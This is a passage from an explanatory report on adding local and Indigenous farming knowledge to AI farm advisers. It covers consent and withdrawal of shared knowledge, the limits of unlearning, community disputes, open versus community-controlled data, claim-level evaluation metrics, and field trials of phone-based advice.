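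Training is much harder to undo, because thousands of texts adjust the same numbers in the model and none of them holds the bean rule alone. The reliable method is to train again from a version that was not trained on the rule. This might take hours for a small fine-tuned model, but for a large general model it could cost many millions of dollars, which no developer would spend for one village.

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget selected material without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). The methods that best preserved a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. When the researchers compressed the models, as developers often do to run them more cheaply, the figure rose to 83%, which showed that the knowledge had been hidden more than removed. Newer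 methods may do better, but a community should not give consent on the assumption that unlearning will work.

An adapter partly solves this problem. It is a small file of extra numbers that a developer trains on top of an existing model while leaving the model unchanged. If one adapter holds what the model learned from one community, deleting the file removes that learning, provided nobody has copied the file or merged it into the model.

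| How the service used the rule | What happens if the growers withdraw it |
|---|---|
| Stored on the growers' own server | They delete it, and the next caller doesn't get it |
| Stored in a company's RAG knowledge base | The company can delete it, but must also clear logs and backups |
| Trained into a separate adapter | The company can delete the adapter and train a new one without the rule |
| Trained into the main model | The company has to go back to an earlier version and retrain |
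| Published in an open collection | Nobody can recall the copies that others have made |

Some communities have demanded deletion anyway. *IKTRACE* describes how the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, required AI repositories to delete improperly extracted data. Deletion can stop new downloads, but people can still use existing copies and models already trained on the data.

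Training a model on this knowledge is hard to reverse, so services should ask for separate permission to do it and treat silence as refusal. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) would serve most purposes just as well.

### Knowledge that several peoples share

Farming knowledge is seldom confined to one people. Aymara- and Quechua-speaking villages in Peru and Bolivia read the Pleiades to forecast rain, and no one can say which village did it first. Requiring a developer to get permission from every village would let one village prevent the others from sharing their own practice, but if one village's permission is enough, the developer can look for the village that asks for the least.

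The Nagoya Protocol gives little help when communities in several countries share the same knowledge. Article 11 requires those countries only to try to cooperate, as appropriate. The rooibos levy is a more useful model because the Khoi and San share the payments without having to settle who discovered what.

Each village could permit an AI advisory system to use its own practice and be named as its source, but could not grant exclusive rights or reveal what a neighbouring village treats as secret. The developer should tell the neighbouring villages before release and give them time to object. It should give more weight to an objection that the details are sacred than to a complaint that another village got the credit.

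### When a community disagrees with itself

Villagers can also disagree about whether to share what they know. A council may want the income from an agreement while elders want to keep the knowledge private, or a young farmer may post a video of something her uncle thinks should stay in the family. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus would leave such decisions to a people's own institutions. Outsiders who bypass those institutions can deal with whoever agrees, and many communities lost control of land this way.

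But a people's institutions may not represent everyone equally. The Expert Mechanism notes that women tend to pass knowledge between generations, and it asks for women's full participation in governing data. A council of men could sell a seed-storage method that only women use. It could also forbid a woman to tell other women about a method she worked out herself, and she would have good reason to object.

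Developers can't settle these disputes, but they can avoid making them worse. They have reason to wait while a serious dispute continues, because people can still share an unpublished rule later but can't take back a published one. However, an elder may die before the community agrees. Recording the elder and keeping the only copy in the village would save the knowledge without deciding who else may hear it.

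### Farmers without Indigenous status

Most farmers in Bihar and many *campesinos* in Latin America do not belong to a recognised Indigenous people, but a company can profit from their knowledge as easily as from Indigenous knowledge.

Indigenous organisations have reasons for resisting a single category that groups them with other farmers. Indigenous peoples claim a right to govern themselves, while other farmers usually claim rights as citizens. If governments treat both as "local stakeholders", they can consult a few farmers' groups and consider the matter closed. The International Indian Treaty Council's *IITC highlights important recommendations in the draft final report* (2026) reports that the Permanent Forum told two health agencies to stop the "conflation of Indigenous Peoples with other groups". Namboodiri reports that the Indigenous Caucus at the WIPO talks was disappointed that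 delegates still would not agree to the word "peoples" in the draft without brackets.

Other farmers have some support in Article 9 of the plant treaty and in the UN's 2018 declaration on the rights of peasants, which includes a right for people working in rural areas to control and protect their traditional and local knowledge. Like the declaration on Indigenous peoples, the peasants' declaration isn't binding.

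A service can respect the distinction between Indigenous peoples and other farmers and still treat all farmers decently. Any growers who explain a rule to an interviewer have a claim to be asked for consent, to be credited and to share any income, whether or not they are a people. An Indigenous people also has a claim to decide through its own government and under its own law, which a group of unrelated growers does not have.

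### An open collection or community control

Developers want a shared collection of farming knowledge that anyone can use. Collis and colleagues recommend making it a digital public good, since every advisory service needs much of the same material. The Gates Foundation already funds GAIA, a project run by CGIAR, CABI and Digital Green, to work on this.

The best argument for openness is that it can help poor farmers elsewhere, and growers who share a rule can still use it themselves. Suppose 10,000 families in other valleys grow beans on the same wet clay. For each family, waiting two weeks has a 60% chance of working, and it gains $30 if it works and loses $20 if it doesn't. The average gain is 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10 per family, or $100,000 a season across all 10,000. If the growers' refusal keeps the rule from those families, the people who miss out on that money are as poor as the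 growers and took nothing from them. African smallholders grow maize, cassava and beans today because these crops, and some knowledge of how to grow them, spread from the Americas.

But the peoples who bred those crops mostly got nothing for them. Open data is also more useful to a company with engineers and computers, which can turn it into a product much sooner than a village can and may then charge the village for it.

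The developers themselves do not want everything to be open. Collis and colleagues found that some partners were reluctant to share data because they worried about their own position, and concluded that the field needs an agreement on which resources are common goods and which are private. If a farm-technology company may keep its customer data private, it is hard to see why a village should have to give away its planting rules.

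The conflict is also limited, because distant farmers lose almost nothing when a rule about one valley's clay or one village's frogs stays local. The rule may be wrong where they live. Restriction does the most harm when a practice works in many places, such as a cheap way to keep beetles out of stored grain. Companies would also most like to sell these practices, so payment matters here. In the bean example, if each family that uses the rule paid a fee of 50 cents, the growers would receive $5,000 a season and the other families would still keep $95,000 of the benefit. A funder could pay the fee instead and keep the advice free.

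Payment doesn't always require tracing each practice to its source, which may be impossible. Governments agreed in 2024 that companies that profit from public databases of genetic sequences should pay into a common fund, the Cali Fund, and that at least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. The payments are voluntary, and the fund covers genetic sequences rather than farming advice. An open collection of farming knowledge could use the same method, with advisory services paying according to their size.

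Communities that don't want to hand over their records could take part through a federated system, which James Love of the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International proposed for traditional medicine at the event that WHO described. In a farming version, a shared index would show only that a growers' group has advice about, for example, beans on wet clay. When a farmer asks about this, the adviser would send the question to the group's server, which would check where she lives and what the group has agreed to, then return an answer or block the request. This would add a delay to calls that are already slow. The server would also be unavailable whenever the village lost power, so the adviser would need the ordinary manual as a fallback.

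Official manuals, pest warnings and safety advice belong in the open collection, and so do practices whose holders agree to publish them. If a farming rule would help many poor families elsewhere, developers should ask its holders for permission to publish it, explain who would benefit and offer to pay. If the community still refuses, developers can test the idea on similar soil and publish their own results, since nobody owns the facts about how seed behaves in a particular soil. They should not do this with sacred knowledge, or where the law or a promise to the community forbids it.

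## How could we tell whether local knowledge improves the advice?

Adding the bean growers' two-week rule to an AI adviser could make no difference, even if the growers agree to share it and a panel of growers and agronomists accepts it. The adviser's search may not find the rule, or farmers may not follow it. Most people in the valley may also know it already, so the benefit would go mainly to newcomers, young farmers and anyone else who would otherwise follow the manual.

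### From the model to the field

Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues say there is still no widely accepted way to assess AI farm advisers. They propose judging them on accuracy, local relevance, trust and safety. In May 2026, IFPRI published *Beyond the model*, a framework by Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues that divides assessment into three levels.

At the model level, developers question the language model and check its facts and reasoning. For the bean rule, they would check whether the model applies it to wet clay and not to the slopes. At the system level, researchers watch people use the whole service to see whether a farmer on the clay can get the answer in her own language and understand it. The process level covers governance, risks and the role of human experts, including who approved the rule and whether the growers can withdraw it.

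Each level can reveal faults that the others miss. Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, found that users of one of its apps had trouble with the buttons for temperature, prices and language. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, which was that users tapped the words next to the icons and nothing happened.

Kpodo and colleagues also want developers to report results separately for women and for different social groups. Their suggested measures include ease of use, reach, trust, adoption and agency, but not harvests or income, so a service could do well at all three levels without anyone knowing whether its users are better off.

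### Checking an answer claim by claim

Digital Green's DG-EVAL works mostly at the model level. Software splits an adviser's answer into single claims and checks whether each one means the same as a golden fact that experts have approved for the same question. If a golden fact recommends 60 kilograms of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice, an answer that gives the same dose "three weeks after transplanting" counts as a match. "Apply urea after transplanting" does not, because it leaves out the dose and the timing.

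Three scores follow from the matches:

precision = claims that match a golden fact / all claims in the answer

recall = golden facts that the answer covers / all golden facts for the question

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when an answer contains claims that are not among the golden facts, and recall falls when it omits golden facts. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low, so a model can't get a high F1 with answers that include only a few of the golden facts. The small Llama 3 8B model had 94.2% precision but only 13.4% recall, so its F1 was 23.5%.

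Digital Green kept 1,197 questions out of the training data for testing. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o Mini's recall on them from 26.2% to 50.3% and its F1 from 37.2% to 51.8%, but precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* defends this trade-off because omitting a dose or a safety warning is riskier than adding something marginal. Four agronomists also compared the two models' answers to 308 questions without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 203 times.

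The fine-tuned model did worst on questions whose answers depend most on circumstances. Its average F1 was 61.1% on irrigation, 44.6% on harvest timing, and 22.7% on harvest timing for vegetables. Digital Green explains that the best harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which are hard to capture in a fixed fact. The model also had fewer training examples for vegetables.

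### When a sound practice lowers the score

In an invented example, a farmer on the valley clay asks how to grow beans. The adviser's answer makes four claims: how deep to sow, how far apart to space the rows, when to weed, and to wait two weeks after the first heavy rain because the clay is wet. The reference set has six golden facts for this question. They include the first three claims but nothing about waiting on clay, so the answer's precision is 75% (3/4) even though all four claims are correct.

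| Answer | Reference set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the growers' rule | Six facts, without the rule | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Without the growers' rule | Six facts, without the rule | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| With the growers' rule | Seven facts, including the rule | 100% | 57% | 73% |
| Without the growers' rule | Seven facts, including the rule | 100% | 43% | 60% |

When the reference set contains only the original six facts, the answer scores higher if it leaves out the growers' rule. A developer who chose between two versions of the adviser by F1 would therefore pick the one that is worse for this farmer. Once reviewers add the rule to the reference set, the answer that includes it scores higher.

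The result would be even worse if the reference set included the manual's advice to sow within a week. DG-EVAL also checks for contradictions, so it could flag the growers' rule as a dangerous error.

Fine-tuning slightly lowered GPT-4o Mini's score on FActScore, which checks a model's claims against Wikipedia, from 0.72 to 0.68. One possible explanation, according to Digital Green, is that Wikipedia lacks specialised farming knowledge, so the test could not detect the improvement. The golden facts similarly lack knowledge specific to one village, so checking advice against them could miss improvements that come from that knowledge.

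The precision score of 53.3% treats false claims, irrelevant claims, and correct claims that no expert had listed alike. Digital Green could count unmatched claims separately and send a sample of them to reviewers, including local growers. Growers could also write reference facts for their own district before anyone sees the model's answers.

### Choosing what to score

Researchers can also test for qualities that accuracy scores leave out. Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo did this for IFPRI in *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond…*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about women in Indian agriculture and examined whether the answers relied on stereotypes, addressed women's practical needs, and recognised the formal and informal rules that hold women back.

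All five models answered that being a good farmer doesn't depend on gender. But they tended to describe women as planners and carers and men as doing the heavy work. They often told women that they "can" get land and inputs, but didn't mention how hard this is. In landowning rural Indian households, women make up barely 14% of landowners. The answers also rarely reflected places such as Bihar, where many men have left to work elsewhere and women run the farms.

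An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this, since "women can own land" is true. Choosing what to score still involves judgement. When the researchers asked how to reduce women's workload, three of the models mainly suggested hand weeders and simple seed planters. Magalhaes and colleagues criticise these as outdated compared with power weeders and motorised sprayers, but a woman with no savings might find the hand weeder more useful.

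The models are now old, and the researchers looked only at first answers to general questions. Their method would still work for testing how an adviser uses local knowledge. Testers could pose as a farmer from a particular valley and ask for planting advice, then score whether the adviser asks about the soil, mentions what growers there do, and says what kind of evidence supports each recommendation.

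### What farmers say and what they do

IFPRI and Digital Green are testing FarmerChat with users in India and Kenya between 2025 and 2027. Researchers watch farmers use it in the field, hold discussions, and check whether farmers can afford to follow the advice. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes early observations in which trust rose when the advice agreed with farmers' own experience and with what other advisory services had told them.

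That is encouraging for anyone who wants to add local knowledge, but it also makes trust an unreliable measure of the advice's quality. A farmer may trust an adviser because it repeats what she already believes, including a sign that is no longer reliable. She might also lose trust for a season in an adviser that correctly told her to stop spraying.

Farmers' own estimates of the benefits are weak evidence too. Most of the 36 Ghanaian farmers in Li and colleagues' survey estimated that the pest adviser had helped them save most of their crop, but nobody compared their harvests with those of similar farmers who had not used it.

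People may also report following advice that they did not follow. In Kenya, researchers who promoted agricultural lime, a powder that makes soil less acidic, compared farmers' survey answers with the discount coupons they had used. Some farmers said they had used lime but had not redeemed a coupon. Of those who named a shop, 17% named one that had not stocked lime in that period, compared with 9% of other farmers. Some of the rest may have bought it elsewhere. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys like the one in which 70% of FarmerChat users said they had applied a recommendation.

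### What trials of phone advice have found

The lime comparison comes from a set of randomised trials, in which researchers use chance to decide who gets a service so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of six text-message programmes that covered 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended lime, and those in four of the programmes also recommended particular fertilisers.

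The messages raised the odds that a farmer would follow a recommendation by a factor of 1.22. If 10% of farmers would have bought lime anyway, this raises the share to about 12%. Most of the effect seemed to fade by the next season unless the farmers got messages again. But a text costs a cent or less, so the researchers estimate that even this small change can repay the cost of the messages many times over. They had no data on yields, so they based this estimate on agronomists' trials of lime and fertiliser. One of the researchers, Michael Kremer, sits on the board of Precision Development, which partly funded the work.

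Two of the programmes sent some farmers general messages about lime and others more detail about how acidic the soil was in their area. The added detail taught farmers more about lime in one programme, but it made no clear difference in either programme to whether they bought any. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024), in *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories*, similarly found that personalised advice based on crop pictures did not significantly improve results over generic advice in India and Kenya.

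These are the best reasons to doubt that local knowledge will help much, but neither trial tested what farmers themselves know. The soil messages mostly gave farmers another reason to buy the same lime, whereas the bean growers' rule would change what a farmer does and when.

A service can also get better results by teaching a practice from elsewhere. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that Digital Green's videos raised yields and estimated profits among women farmers in Bihar. The videos taught a rice-growing method first developed in Madagascar.

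### Why yield can mislead

Average yield can hide the most important effect of farming advice. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied Ama Krushi, a free service in Odisha, India, that sends farmers recorded advice by phone and answers their questions. It tailors the advice to details such as the crop, the area and the type of land. The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered the service to a random half.

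The service raised the average yield by only 1.74%. But in areas that had too little rain in the second year, it made farmers 21% less likely to lose more than half their crop. In areas with too much rain in the first year, it raised the harvest by 9%. It did not help farmers hit by sudden river floods. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, which built the service with the state government, but the team checked the survey results against satellite images of the fields.

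Comparing yields can even make the worse advice look better. In an invented example, a maize farmer gets either standard advice that requires $90 of inputs per hectare or local advice that requires $40. Maize sells for $0.25 a kilogram, and one year in five is bad.

| Per hectare | Standard advice | Local advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yield in a good year | 1,200 kg | 1,050 kg |
| Yield in a bad year | 300 kg | 700 kg |
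| Average yield over five years | 1,020 kg | 980 kg |
| Average profit | $165 | $205 |
| Profit in the bad year | −$15 | $135 |

The standard advice produces a higher average yield, and the difference is larger if the trial covers only good years. But the local advice earns the family $40 more a year and spares them a loss in the year when they are least able to borrow. The result could just as easily be the opposite, since a local variety that survives drought might yield so little in good years that the family would do better with the standard one and some savings.

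Profit is much harder to measure than yield because it varies so widely between farms. Cole and colleagues calculated that they would have needed a survey about ten times as large to measure the effect on profit precisely. Yield is also difficult to measure. The satellite and survey results agreed only when both used the plot size measured at the start, and farmers don't always plant the same area each season.

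### Trials of AI advisers now under way

Services have often spread faster than the evidence for them. FarmerChat, for example, passed a million users while the first large trials of its effects were still running. IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) cites this lag in evidence as one reason many digital farming projects in India don't get beyond the pilot stage.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, and runs until March 2027. A quarter of the villages get help installing the chatbot FarmerChat, a quarter see a short video of a local farmer, a quarter get both, and a quarter get neither. The video is meant to raise farmers' ambitions and encourage new ideas, so comparing these groups won't show whether the farmer's knowledge improves the chatbot's answers.

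A second FarmerChat trial covers 317 villages in Ethiopia. In some villages, extension agents get training in the app; in others, they also introduce it to farmers; the rest get neither. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, expect the trial to detect a change in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more. Detecting a 5% change with the same design would take roughly 18 times as many villages, or about 5,600. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller pilot in Kenya that compares an AI service with no new service and is due to end in January 2027.

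A trial in northern Nigeria comes closest to the design needed to test local knowledge. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, give farmers in all 240 villages a chatbot. In a quarter of the villages, it gives a single estimate of what fertiliser will earn. In the others, it also explains how much the result could vary, in some cases with a video or an investment game. Because all the groups have a chatbot, any difference between them must come from the content or from how the researchers introduce it.

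None of these trials isolates the effect of adding local knowledge. Simulations are quicker, but they don't provide that evidence either. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) reports that a new adviser raised profits by 17% to 23% over official recommendations across 11 maize seasons in South Asia, but those seasons were simulated in a crop-growth model where the farmer follows every instruction. If the model has no equation for seed rotting in wet clay, it will show the growers' rule as a delay with no benefit.

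### A trial of local knowledge

A trial could use the Nigerian design but vary the local content. Researchers would first record local practices in every village, with the consent of the people who hold them. They would then choose half the villages at random and give farmers there an adviser that can draw on the records for their area. Farmers in the other villages would get an adviser with the same model, languages and manuals, but without the records. Recording in every village matters because a workshop about sowing dates could change how people farm even if the adviser never mentions the results.

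Assigning each village to a single version makes neighbours less likely to share advice across versions. In the Rwandan lime programme, farmers who got no messages but belonged to a group where others did had 14% higher odds of buying lime than farmers in groups where no one got messages. A good planting rule could spread the same way, so villages with different versions should also be some distance apart.

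The researchers should randomise only practices whose value is uncertain. If they already know that a standard recommendation destroys crops on some soils, they should warn everyone.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Profit | Value of the crops sold and eaten, minus all costs, including the family's labour |
| Losses in bad years | Share of households that lose more than half a crop, over several seasons |
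| Input costs | Receipts or shop records, as well as farmers' memories |
| Trust | Whether farmers follow sound answers and question doubtful ones |
| Knowledge passed on | Whether young people can judge the soil or recognise a sign in the field, and who taught them |

The effect on young farmers' own knowledge would take the longest to measure. An adviser could raise incomes while young farmers stop asking their elders, and then nobody would notice when a rule no longer fits the land. It could also encourage them to learn, for example by telling them to squeeze a handful of soil and ask a neighbour what to feel for. Researchers could take a sample of young people from each village into a field before the trial and again several years later, and ask them to judge whether the soil is ready.

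Even a large trial could fail to detect a real benefit if the local records changed only a few answers. Suppose they change the advice for one farmer in five, and each of those farmers earns $30 more as a result. The average gain across all farmers is then $6. The number of farmers a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an average gain of $6 takes about 25 times as many farmers as detecting one of $30.

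Software can reduce this problem by writing both versions of the answer when a farmer asks her first question of the season, sending the one assigned to her village and storing the other. Researchers can then compare only the farmers in each group whose two versions differed. The trial would need about five times as many farmers as it would if the records changed everyone's advice, rather than 25 times as many. Researchers could reduce the number further by starting in districts where growers are known to disagree with the manual.

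The stored answers would also help explain a disappointing result. If the two versions rarely differed, the local records were not reaching farmers. If they differed often but farmers in both groups sowed on the same day, the farmers probably knew the rule already or ignored the adviser. If farmers followed the local advice and earned no more, the practice may not work as well as its holders believe.
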